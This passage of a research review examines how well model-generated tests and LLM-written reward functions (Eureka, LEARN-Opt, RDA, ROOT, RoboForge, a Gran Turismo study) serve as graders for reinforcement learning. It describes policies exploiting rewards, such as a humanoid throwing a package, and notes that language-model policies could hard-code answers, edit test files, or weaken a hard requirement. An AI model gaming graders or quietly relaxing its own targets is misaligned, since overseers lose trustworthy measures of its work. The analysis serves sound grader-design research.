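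RobustTests had the highest diversity, about 7% above CodeContests+, and produced the best policy. Higher diversity went with better training results in this study, but there were only a few test sets to compare, and the researchers had designed their selection step to increase diversity. Removing that step lowered the all-or-nothing score from 67.8% to 66.8%, which is better evidence that diversity helps, though the effect is small.

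The runs without the check for invalid inputs show the harm from false rejections more clearly. Omitting the check lowered the score by 1.8 points with the all-or-nothing reward and by 1.2 with partial credit. Partial credit helps because a correct program that fails one invalid test still scores higher than a program that fails many. The difference may be only a few hundredths, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so small differences still guide training when no attempt passes every test.

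The check removed about 30% of the generated tests, but manual inspection found that about 10% of the rest were still invalid. If these were spread evenly and each one failed correct programs, a correct program would pass all 40 tests only 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰), and the policy could hardly have learned anything. So the invalid tests must be concentrated in certain problems, or correct programs must often produce the expected output even on invalid inputs.

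### Different models as test writers

In these studies, human solutions supplied the right answers. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) had models predict the answers as well. Its test writer is given a problem and a faulty program, and produces an input and the expected output. During training, it earns a reward for a correct output and another if the program also fails the test. Whenever it succeeds, a second model samples new programs until one passes the test but is still wrong, which becomes the next target. The targets therefore get harder as the test writer improves.

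The researchers then used three models' tests to train a fourth model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write programs. On a separate set of 911 faulty programs, the three test writers had scored as follows, in per cent:

| Test writer | Correct expected output | Correct output and breaks the program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.6 | 14.4 |
| UTGen 7B (trained on fixed examples) | 31.8 | 16.2 |
| ATGen 7B | 74.4 | 37.0 |

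The policy trained with ATGen's tests solved clearly more problems than the other two, both in APPS and in a set of Codeforces problems. This experiment is the closest in this section to a test of predictive validity, because the test writer varied and its scores could have predicted the result. But there were only three writers, and ATGen led on both measures, so the experiment can't show which measure mattered.

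During training with Qwen2.5-7B's tests, the average reward levelled off at about 0.7. This reward was the mean of three parts, two of which concerned only formatting and had already reached 1.0, so the part that depended on the tests must have been about 0.1. Tests that only missed bugs would have made rewards easier to earn. A low reward would be expected if most tests required a wrong output, as about three quarters of this model's did, so false rejections probably explain much of the difference.

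Li and colleagues also found that inputs likely to break a program tend to have correct outputs that are hard to predict. They trained one version of the test writer with a reward for finding such inputs, even when it predicted the wrong output. This version found an input that could expose the bug 62.6% of the time and predicted the correct output 44.7% of the time. Another version, rewarded only when the whole test worked, had rates of 47.5% and 67.7%. Each version produced a usable test that broke the program about 30% of the time. A reference solution removes this trade-off by supplying the correct output, which is one reason why results from methods that have one are weak evidence of how well a model would do without it.

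The researchers conclude that generated tests can replace human-written ones in training. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they compared the three generators only with one another and not with a policy trained on human-written tests.

### Discarding tests that reject known-good solutions

When a problem has several human solutions, disagreement between their outputs can also reveal faulty tests. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this check at Meta to build a training set, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. For each contest problem, a language model wrote ten input generators, and the researchers drew 15 candidate tests from each. They kept a test only if the human solutions agreed on its output.

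When accepted solutions disagree on an input, the input is often invalid. If a problem specifies that every year is positive, correct programs may treat the year −4 differently, and a test that used it would reject some of them. But discarding every input that causes disagreement can also remove a valuable test. Suppose one accepted solution wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year. The solutions would disagree on the year 1900, so the rule would discard it, even though the collection has no other test that catches this error.

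Chambon and colleagues acknowledge that when a solution newly fails, the test may be bad, the solution may be mislabelled or the problem may be unsuitable. They therefore also relabelled or removed solutions that the new tests contradicted, and dropped problems with few correct solutions or many wrongly accepted ones. Of the original 12,275 problems, 2,723 remained. HardTestGen applies a simpler version of the rule, which requires two human solutions to agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

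Training with the additional correctness tests didn't improve scores on LiveCodeBench:

| Policy | Original tests (%) | With more correctness tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 52.7 | 50.7 |
| CWM 32B | 56.4 | 55.3 |

The policies wrote faster programs. In comparisons with the original CWM 32B policy, the median correct program from the policy trained on more tests was faster 73% of the time. The LiveCodeBench scores don't reflect this because the researchers ignored time limits on that benchmark.

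The paper also reports how often a program was both correct and faster than the typical human solution on the paper's own problems. For CWM 32B, adding large test inputs that expose slow programs raised this rate from 30.7% to about 35.6%, while rewarding speed directly raised it to 50.4%. Whether better tests lead to a better policy therefore depends on whether the evaluation measures what the tests check more strictly. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the agreement rule, because the original runs also had fewer tests.

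### How large the gains are compared with chance

Chambon and colleagues repeated some of their training runs to measure how much the results vary. On correctness, the 95% margin for a single run was 1.4 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.1 for CWM 32B. On a fixed set of problems, two runs therefore have to differ by about 2.0 points for Qwen or 1.6 for CWM before the difference exceeds run-to-run variation. The choice of problems adds more uncertainty, with a margin of about 4.3 points for a set of 302, although comparing two policies on the same problems cancels some of it.

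By that standard, most of the apparent losses on LiveCodeBench are within the noise, and so are many of the gains elsewhere. The differences of 2.5 points in the HardTestGen experiment and 2.4 in the RobustTests experiment are only slightly larger than the variation expected between repeated runs, and Shi and colleagues found a similar improvement with CodeHacker. These comparisons used different models and training methods, so the margins are only a rough guide. But several independent studies found that stronger tests helped, and together they make a real effect more likely than any one of them does alone.

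These studies don't establish that training improves in proportion to any measure of test quality. Most compared only two or three levels of quality, and several kinds of error changed at once. The clearest evidence about individual kinds of error comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that both types do harm, and from the RobustTests runs without the check for invalid inputs.

### What the pipelines leave to people

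The policies in these experiments had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. A stronger policy writes more correct programs, so the same tests have higher precision, as the GPT-4o results in the HardTestGen study show. But developers also give stronger policies harder problems, which lowers precision. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

All the experiments except Moya and colleagues' digit task used self-contained programming problems, mostly from contests. These problems have precise statements, known solutions and programs that read an input and print an output. Tasks that involve a large software project or a business document rarely have all three, and they give a policy more ways to exploit the grader. Zhang and colleagues say that their method applies mainly where a correct solution is available.

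Researchers also designed the pipelines, deciding which kinds of input to request, how to detect invalid tests and when to discard a problem. The language models wrote the inputs, generators and checking programs. The researchers' decisions made a large difference in HardTestGen, even though GPT-4o wrote the tests in every version. When GPT-4o only wrote inputs directly, the tests had a precision of 42.4% on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs. Adding the random and category-based generators raised this to 64.7%, and adding inputs designed to break particular wrong solutions raised it to 79.2%.

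## Eureka: language models writing reward code for simulated robots

SWT-Bench and TestGenEval score the tests a model writes, but neither benchmark involves training a policy on those tests. Since 2023, robotics researchers have judged model-written rewards by training simulated robots on them and measuring how well the robots do the task.

### The reward design problem

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, state the problem formally, following a 2010 definition by Singh, Lewis and Barto. A reward design problem has four parts:

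- M, the environment: its possible states, the actions available and the rules by which actions change the state.
- 𝓡, the set of possible reward functions.
- A_M, a learning algorithm that takes a reward function R and returns a trained policy, A_M(R).
- F, the fitness function, which gives any policy a number for how well it does the real task.

The goal is to find the R in 𝓡 that maximises

F(A_M(R)).

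The designer can learn about F only by submitting policies and seeing their scores. In Eureka, the designer is a language model, which also gets a natural-language description of the task and must return R as code.

In one of the tasks, a robot arm has to open a cabinet. F is 1 if the cabinet is open past a set point and 0 otherwise, which gives an untrained policy very little to learn from. A useful R might reward the arm for approaching the handle, then gripping it, then pulling. This is reward shaping, but without the guarantee that Ng and his co-authors proved for potential-based shaping, so the designer uses F to check whether the added rewards steered the policy away from opening the cabinet.

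### Two earlier systems

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the language model a much smaller part of the job. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote a set of simple reward terms in advance, and GPT-4 chose the settings. The total reward is

R = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)),

where s is the state and a the action. Each rᵢ is zero when some condition holds, such as the robot's body being at height ψᵢ. The function nᵢ turns any deviation into a cost, and wᵢ is its weight. If the target height is 0.5 metres, the robot is at 0.3 and the weight is 2, this term contributes −0.4 when the cost is simply the size of the deviation.

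GPT-4 first fills in a template that describes the motion in words, then converts the description into code that sets the targets and weights. Without the written description, it often left out steps. For example, when the task was to open a drawer, its code rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. Instead of training a policy, the system uses a planning program that recalculates the robot's next movements at every step, so a user can watch the result and correct it immediately.

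The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the model combined ready-made movements. But the researchers had to write a new template for each type of robot, and the rewards couldn't change during a task.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed the preset terms. GPT-4 wrote the whole reward function from an instruction and a compact description of the environment, and reinforcement learning trained a policy on it. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, these policies did at least about as well as policies trained on experts' rewards. On four of those, they learned faster or succeeded more often.

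GPT-4 got one of the better results, on a door-opening task, by omitting the final stage of the expert's reward, which was for holding the door steady. It wrote its reward after seeing an example for another task. Without that stage, the policy had less to learn and finished the task slightly differently. A reward that ignores a requirement can look like an improvement if the measure of success doesn't check that requirement.

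GPT-4 wrote these rewards without using the success measure. It corrected code that crashed, but otherwise got feedback only when a person watched the robot and commented. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% for rewards that had started from an example. The researchers gave the comments themselves after viewing only videos and learning curves, not the code.

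### How Eureka searches

Eureka also has GPT-4 write the whole function, but it adds an automatic search guided by F. Each round works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the part of the environment's source code that defines what the policy observes. Any existing reward code is left out.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions independently.
3. Reinforcement learning trains one policy on each candidate that runs, and F scores the policies.
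4. A program summarises how training went with the best candidate. It lists the value of each reward component, and of F, at regular points during training.
5. GPT-4 receives that candidate and its summary, and writes 16 new versions.

The prompt also includes instructions for interpreting the summary. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If a component hardly changes, the policy isn't learning to improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is far larger than the others, GPT-4 should scale it down. This advice is the same for every task, but it still supplies human expertise about rewards.

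A run has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues did five separate runs per task, so Eureka could try up to

16 × 5 × 5 = 400

reward functions for each task. It then kept the best one. A run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so a task took less than five days. This is affordable only because the simulator trains many copies of the robot at once.

### An object-rotation reward and its edits

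In the ShadowHand task, a simulated five-fingered hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. When it succeeds, it gets a new target, and F counts how many it reaches in a row. Four numbers describe an orientation. Let q be the object's current orientation, g the target and q · g the sum of the products of their matching numbers, which is 1 when the two are identical. In one run, GPT-4's reward in the first round was

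d = |q · g − 1| / 2, reward = exp(−20d).

A perfect match earns a reward of 1. If q · g is 0.9, the object is about 52 degrees off, d is 0.05, and the reward is 0.37.

The policy trained on this reward reached 9.29 targets in a row at its best. The summary showed that the rotation reward had risen early in training and then stayed at around 0.3. GPT-4 judged this component mostly adequate and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. With ω as the speed of rotation, the penalty was

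exp(−10(ω − 5)) if ω is above 5, otherwise 0.

The score rose to 10.43, but this penalty doesn't do what GPT-4 said it would. The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold, 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and only 0.00005 at a speed of 6. It discourages the hand from crossing the threshold but hardly penalises spinning far above it. The higher score doesn't show that the penalty helped, because Eureka trains only one policy on each candidate and the difference could be luck.

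Ma and colleagues illustrate the kinds of edit Eureka makes with a longer reward for turning an object. Here x is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip:

| Part of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | exp(−20d) | exp(−30d) |
| Fingertip distance | x | exp(−10x), limited to between 0 and 1 |
| Speed penalty | None | exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) if ω is above 0.5 |
| Total | Rotation + distance | 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × penalty |

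The Eureka paper describes the change to the distance term as a new functional form, but it also corrects a mistake. The original term gave a higher reward when the hand kept its fingers away from the object, while the new one gives a higher reward when they are close. The speed penalty again shrinks as the object spins faster.

A search that keeps whichever reward code trains the best policy can correct some errors in the code and leave others in place. That is fine for training a robot, but it means a high fitness score doesn't prove that the reward code works as designed.

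### Comparison with expert rewards

The evaluation covered 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with the simulator Isaac Gym and ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The other 20, from the Dexterity benchmark, require two robot hands to do things like pass an object or open a bottle. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's reward functions with the original ones, written by the researchers who designed the tasks. They trained five new policies on each final reward function.

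For the Isaac tasks, whose fitness functions have different scales, they report a human normalized score:

(method − sparse) / |human − sparse|.

"Sparse" is the result of training directly on F. If sparse training scores 2, the expert's reward 6 and Eureka 8, Eureka's normalized score is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 1.5, which is 50% higher than the expert's score of 1.

The paper's headline figure, an average normalized improvement of 52%, is relative to the gap between expert and sparse rewards, so it doesn't mean that the robots succeeded 52% more often. When the expert's reward is barely better than sparse training, a modest gain produces a large score, and one Eureka reward for the cabinet task scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The upper limit stops a few tasks from dominating the average, but the lower limit hides how far Eureka fell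 below sparse training on any task where it did worse.

*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists an average success rate on the Dexterity tasks of 55.3% for Eureka and 45.9% for the expert rewards.

The paper's other headline claim is that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of tasks. But the results section reports that Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with them on all 9 Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure includes ties. The appendix breaks down the Dexterity results in a bar chart, but the paper never states how many of the 24 were clear wins. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) more accurately describes the result as expert-level reward design on 83% of the tasks.

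The human rewards had an advantage because the benchmarks' designers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit them, and Eureka used the same settings. But Eureka could choose from up to 400 candidate rewards using the same measure that decided the final comparison. Training new policies on the winning candidate reduces the risk that it won by luck, but the experts may have tried far fewer versions.

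The experts' rewards also weren't necessarily close to the best possible. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results are suboptimal. In one experiment, Eureka started from the expert's reward for pouring from a kettle and raised the success rate from 11% to 91% in a single round of edits. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

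### What the search adds to the model

Eureka's rewards were on average worse than the experts' in the first round and surpassed them only in later rounds. The headline results therefore reflect GPT-4 combined with repeated training and feedback.

Ma and colleagues tested whether multiple rounds helped by comparing two rounds of 16 candidates with a single round of 32. Two rounds did better on both sets of tasks. Ma and colleagues call the evolutionary search "indispensable", but this experiment covers only the first two of its five rounds.

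The summary of reward components also helped. When GPT-4 saw only the fitness scores, the average normalized score on the Isaac tasks was 28.6% lower, and the drop was largest on the tasks with the most complex robots. This makes sense, because GPT-4 can't tell from a low fitness score whether the hand never reached the object or reached it and turned it the wrong way.

Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered performance, but the rewards still matched or beat the expert-written ones on most Isaac tasks. If a good search can make up for a weaker model, a good Eureka result is only partly evidence of the model's own skill.

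### The slower gait that people preferred

For the humanoid, F measures only forward speed. To test whether people could steer the robot towards a natural running style, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summaries with written comments, and GPT-4 wrote one reward per round.

The first policy made the robot move by squat-jumping. After a person complained, GPT-4 added rewards for alternating the legs and staying upright, and the robot waddled like a duck with its torso close to the ground. GPT-4 then added a penalty for a low torso, and the robot hopped on one foot. The term meant to reward alternating legs only compared two joint positions at each instant, which doesn't require the legs to take turns. GPT-4's next version discouraged hopping but dropped the penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

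The researchers then showed 20 students from outside the project two videos in random order, one of the robot trained with human comments and one of the robot trained with Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, although it ran a bit slower. The study is small and covers a single task, but it shows that people don't always prefer the policy with the higher fitness.

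*RDA* (2026), which presents a newer reward-writing agent of the same name, measures this difference separately. On a set of humanoid tasks, robots trained with RDA's rewards succeeded about as often as those trained with Eureka's, but followed the instructions more closely.

### What the task leaves out

Most importantly, Eureka did not have to define success. The benchmarks supplied the fitness function F for all 29 tasks, and Eureka could query it hundreds of times. Someone building a grader for language-model training usually has to create the equivalent of F. For example, a program that reliably recognised a correct version of parse_date would already be most of the grader. *REvolve* (Hazra and Sygkounas, 2025) lists the need for a fitness function as a difference between Eureka and its own method, which relies on human judgement.

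The fitness functions also didn't always match the tasks well. In the kettle task, the robot has to pour water into a bucket, but F checks only whether the spout is close to the bucket. In DoorOpenInward, the official description given to GPT-4 describes closing an open door, while F apparently rewards opening it, as the name suggests. With F available, the search can recover from a misleading description because policies that close the door will score zero. Without F, a model that followed the description would write a reward for the wrong task and could not detect the error.

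Eureka also depends on cheap training. Mechanize estimates that language-model training takes $2,400 of computing per task, so trying 400 graders for one task would cost almost $1 million. Changing the grader for one task would also probably have too small an effect on the model to measure. A grader's author therefore needs to find most faults without training on each version.

The robot's policy is much simpler than a language model. It receives between 4 and 446 numbers, such as joint positions and speeds, and controls up to 52 movements. It can exploit a badly written reward, as the squat-jumping and hopping show, but it can't read the reward code, edit a test file or search for the answer. Its exploits are also easy to see in a video, unlike hard-coded answers hidden in a program.

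Of the eight skills involved in building a grader, Eureka mainly exercises score design and the part of diagnosis and repair that involves reading training curves. It requires little specification and almost no hardening against deliberate cheating.

### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

Unlike the unit-test benchmarks, Eureka measures whether a reward works when a policy learns from it. A reward can encode the goal correctly and still fail because one component is so large that it outweighs the rest, or because the reward is nearly zero until the task is almost complete. Training reveals these problems, but running the code on a few right and wrong attempts might not.

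Training can also show that a reward that looks wrong works well. Ma and colleagues calculated the correlation between the values of Eureka's rewards and those of the expert-written rewards during training. Most were only weakly correlated, and a few of the best were negatively correlated, including the cabinet reward that scored 11.98 (a correlation of −0.30). A benchmark that scored rewards by their similarity to an expert's would have given these rewards low scores.

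Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward can perform very differently when the learning algorithm or its settings change. They used a single simulator and algorithm, apart from one humanoid task in another simulator, where Eureka's reward led to a speed of 7.68 and the official one to 5.92.

Eureka's results don't rank language models by their skill at writing rewards, and later papers that reuse its tasks mostly compare search methods. *RF-Agent* (2026) allows each method 80 reward functions in total, and *MLREF* (2026) runs every method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Using the same model throughout makes the comparison of methods fairer but reveals little about which models are better. Isaac Gym is obsolete, so *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses a version of Eureka for its replacement, Isaac Lab. That paper uses the small model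 GPT-4.1 nano because its researchers found it comparable to larger models such as GPT-4 at generating rewards. If that is right, these tasks may be too easy to separate current models.

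## Reward design when no ready-made measure of success exists

Eureka could check every reward function against a measure of success that researchers had written. Later methods get less help, but most still get some, such as a success test in the environment's code, comments from a person or a description that names the quantity to measure. Results from methods that get less help are better evidence of whether a language model can decide what success is.

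### When researchers supply the score

One line of work keeps Eureka's fitness function and improves the search for rewards. RF-Agent arranges its reward functions in a tree and uses their scores to choose which one to revise next. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the language model three roles. In the first, the model proposes unusual rewards; in the second, it makes cautious changes to the best reward so far; and in the third, it combines parts of successful ones. All three roles draw on a pool of the five best rewards, so a bad round can't erase earlier progress.

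Chang and colleagues compared the methods on six Isaac Gym tasks with the same language model, Qwen3-Max. The scores are human normalized, as in the Eureka paper, so the expert's reward scores 1:

| Method | Reward functions tried per task | Average score | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 80 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 80 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 80 | 2.49 | 1.36 |

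The last column, calculated from the results for each task, shows that most of the difference comes from the cabinet-opening task. The expert's reward is again weak on that task, so R2E's perfect result there counts as 8.1. The better searches still lead without that task, but by much less.

Both methods also depend on checking the score many times, and neither has to work out what the score should measure. On a two-handed task with a pen, Chang and colleagues report a success rate of 39% after R2E had tried 16 reward functions and 90% after it had tried 80.

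### Deriving a measure from a description

LEARN-Opt, the method introduced in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, does have to work this out. It receives a text description of the robot, including its sensors and controls, and a one-line objective, such as making a four-legged "ant" run forward as fast as possible. It then works as follows:

1. The language model writes eight reward functions, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on each.
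2. The system records how each policy moves as a table of numbers.
3. The model reasons about what good behaviour would look like, proposes a way to measure it and writes code that ranks the policies. For the ant, a sensible measure would be average forward speed. The model does this three times, producing three separate judges.
4. The judges vote for the best policy. The model sees the winning reward and its measurements, and writes eight variations.

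The system repeats training, voting and revision for five rounds with the same judges. The researchers also ran a version that used their own measures of success instead of the model's. Comparing the two versions comes close to isolating the value of a supplied score.

They ran each method ten times per task, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. They then retrained policies on each final reward with four new random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in training. The table shows the average over all ten runs:

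| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with supplied measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
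| Cabinet: share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

On the ant task, LEARN-Opt nearly matched the original reward when it was given measures of success. Without them, the ant was about a quarter slower, and its speed varied far more between runs (a standard deviation of 2.50 instead of 0.41). The quadcopter also did much worse. Deriving the measures made almost no difference for the humanoid and the cabinet. The pole results were better without the supplied measures, but those runs varied so much that this could be chance.

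The researchers conclude, mainly from the best of the ten runs, that LEARN-Opt performs as well as Eureka or better. The best LEARN-Opt reward for the ant gave a speed of 8.07, compared with 7.82 for Eureka. But the researchers used their own measures of success to identify the best runs. Someone without such a measure would need another way to choose among the ten results, and the average run did worse than the original reward on every task.

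The comparison with Eureka is also uneven because Eureka receives source code, while LEARN-Opt receives a description that the researchers compiled from documentation and source code. The researchers attribute Eureka's poor result on the cabinet task to a mismatch between the code it received and the objective.

In these descriptions, a person has already identified the relevant quantity. The cart description defines "upright" as a pole angle of zero, and the quadcopter description lists the distance to the target among the sensor readings. The model still has to choose and code a measure.

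A search can also overfit, producing a reward that works less well outside the conditions of the search. LEARN-Opt's best cabinet reward kept the cabinet open 82% of the time with the seed used in the search, but 52% with new seeds. The drop doesn't matter much if the aim is a single working robot, since the good policy already exists, but it matters more if other people will reuse the reward.

### Watching how the robot does the task

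A success test can be correct and still not check whether the task was done the way someone wanted. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid that must stand behind a package, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka's reward trained the robot to throw the package, and the test counted this as success because the package reached the target.

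RDA uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into smaller steps and write rewards for them. After training, GPT-5 looks at images of the robot's movements and scores each step 0, 0.5 or 1. It then explains what went wrong and revises the steps and the reward code.

In one round, the robot pushed the package by leaning its chest against it. GPT-5 responded by multiplying the reward for moving the package by

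min(contact of left hand, contact of right hand).

If the left hand's contact scores 0.8 and the right hand's scores 0, the average is 0.4 but the minimum is 0. With the minimum, the robot earns nothing for moving the package until both hands touch it. Shi and colleagues recommend a similar hard gate for essential facts in office documents.

On this task, the robot soon moved the package to the target every time, but its first successful policies scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. Later rounds raised that score to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. In an experiment on this and one other task, adding the visual analysis to a version of Eureka raised its instruction-following score from 0.35 to 0.82.

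However, RDA's prompts include the environment's success condition and the policy's success rate, so it doesn't have to define success from scratch. For plugging in a charger, for example, the code specifies how close the plug must be to its goal position and angle. GPT-5 mainly adds a judgement about how the robot reaches that goal.

Lee and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4.1, to score how well the robots followed instructions. Part of the improvement could therefore come from GPT-4.1 giving high scores to behavior similar to what the judge that guided the search scored highly.

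*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on video. Its tasks include making a robot dog trot, pace or canter, and making the ant crawl sideways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the rewards, and Gemini 3.1 Pro describes how the movement in the resulting videos differs from the request.

ROOT keeps every reward, policy and observation in a tree. One instance of Claude proposes the next change, another criticises it, and a third decides which earlier reward to revise and how. At the end, the system selects a policy by comparing descriptions of how well each one matched the request. The search uses training statistics and other measurements as well as video.

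A panel of three other video models gave ROOT an average score of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the best alternative. People preferred it to the alternatives in 51 to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task. The researchers also removed parts of the system on three tasks:

| Version | Panel's rating (out of 5) | Accuracy of movement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.98 | 51.2 |
| No record of earlier attempts | 2.80 | 10.7 |
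| No record and no video feedback | 1.84 | 1.9 |

Video feedback helped, but remembering earlier attempts helped more. How much each helped is uncertain because the reported variation comes from testing the selected policies several times, not from repeating the searches.

The movement scores, which Sadikoglu and colleagues calculated from the simulator's data, also show a weakness in the panel of video judges. The panel gave a method called LAPP 3.94 out of 5 for its trot, but LAPP's movement score was 0%. That score multiplies ratings for staying upright, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so failing on any one of them can bring it to zero. The panel evidently missed or excused a serious failure, even though it also received facts from the simulator.

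But the calculated score isn't always the better guide. For the crab crawl, Text2Reward had the highest score for leg coordination, 65.2% compared with 47.7% for ROOT. The panel still strongly preferred ROOT's crawl, and people preferred ROOT to the alternatives taken together. A crab-like crawl involves posture as well as the order in which the feet touch the ground. Someone has to decide how much each matters, which can't be determined from the video or the contact data.

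### A person's comments in a racing game

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to replace the success measure in a commercial racing game. They used a deliberately vague instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They compared against GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, whose reward function had been refined by experts over a long period.

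In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, and reinforcement learning trains agents on up to five of them. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of agents using video and driving data, and a statistical model ranks the agents based on those comparisons. One of the researchers then watches the best agent and writes comments for the next round.

The system chooses which rewards to train by checking them against earlier comparisons. If a reward function agrees with P of n comparisons, its alignment score is

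σ = (2P − n) / n.

A reward that agrees with 8 out of 10 comparisons scores 0.6, and random guessing scores 0 on average. Filtering out low-scoring rewards is meant to save the compute of training on bad ones, but the score needed about 100 comparisons before it predicted GPT-4.1's choices between agents clearly better than chance. Each round produced only ten, so the researchers doubt that the filter helped.

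They repeated the whole process ten times and also tested two simpler versions. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents:

| Version | Valid agents | Agents that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with a person's comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with a person's comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
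| Full system with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Replacing the person's comments with a language model's reduced the number of valid agents from ten to three, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Too few agents beat GT Sophy to separate the versions on that measure. The agents without human comments could drive fast, but the researchers think they did worse mostly because they exceeded the limits on collisions and leaving the track.

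GPT-4.1 compared agents fairly well. It agreed with people familiar with the game 74% of the time, and those people agreed with one another 79% of the time. The people judged from video, but GPT-4.1 depended on the driving data, and its agreement fell to 63% when it had only video.

Choosing the better of two agents is easier than deciding whether either is good enough. But if all five agents break the rules, a ranking still produces a winner, and the next round builds on that winner. A person can point out that the winner is breaking the rules.

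### A Eureka-style loop with GPT-6 Astra

Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best. *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra on 19 tasks with four robots. Two were existing designs, and Astra had designed the other two, an ostrich and a gorilla.

In the Eureka-style version, Astra revised only the reward code after seeing how the policy performed. In RoboForge, the researchers' own method, Astra first wrote a reference motion for the policy to imitate and could then revise the motion, the reward or both. A third version kept the first accepted motion fixed. A fourth gave Astra the training tools but no instructions on how to use them.

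In a user study with 57 participants, the average ratings for following the task and moving well were:

| Version | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Eureka-style loop | 2.10 |
| Fixed reference motion | 3.60 |
| Astra without a prescribed method | 3.61 |
| RoboForge | 3.97 |

The low rating for the Eureka-style loop doesn't mean that Astra writes worse rewards than GPT-4. RoboForge's tasks include handstands and stylised walks, which are harder to capture in a single score than most of Eureka's original tasks. RoboForge also allows at most three training runs per task, while the original Eureka experiments used up to 400 reward functions. If the Eureka-style version had a similar limit, its search had little chance to correct a poor first reward.

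Astra tended to avoid that approach. When no method was prescribed, it created a reference motion in 16 of the 19 tasks and revised it in 7. A reference motion specifies where the robot's body and limbs should be at each moment, so it is a detailed, model-written definition of success. With one, the policy doesn't have to learn for itself what a handstand or a wave looks like.

A model that writes its own target can also change it, and RoboForge revised the reference motion in 11 tasks. In one, Astra had planned a high-stepping walk in which two feet left the ground at once, but the robot's rear legs kept collapsing, so Astra switched to lifting one foot at a time. The request allowed either gait, so the change was sensible. But a model could also weaken a requirement that is hard for the policy to meet, so someone still has to check each revision against the original request.

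### Tests on physical robots

A reward can also work in simulation because the trained policy exploits errors in the simulated physics, and such a reward may fail on a physical robot. DrEureka, a 2024 follow-up to Eureka, addresses the move from simulation to real robots. Lee and colleagues say it showed that telling the language model about safety makes its rewards harder to exploit.

Sadikoglu and colleagues transferred ROOT's trotting policy to a real Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog. The robot kept the alternating diagonal steps of a trot over seven or eight trials. Its rhythm was more regular than with the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained on a human-written reward, but the manufacturer's controller better synchronized the two legs in each diagonal pair. Li, He and colleagues corrected the remaining faults in the gorilla's design by hand and then built it. It walked and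 waved using policies trained in simulation.

These demonstrations make it less likely that the policies worked only because of a simulator error, but they cover just three behaviours. They also test the movement and not whether the reward encodes the right goal, since a physical robot can carry out a wrong goal just as well.

### How much of the skill survives

The LEARN-Opt and Gran Turismo experiments come closest to measuring what is lost when people give less guidance about what counts as success. In both, some of the best results held up, but results became less reliable. LEARN-Opt's ants were slower on average and less consistent, and most of the racing agents trained without a person's comments exceeded the limits on collisions and leaving the track.

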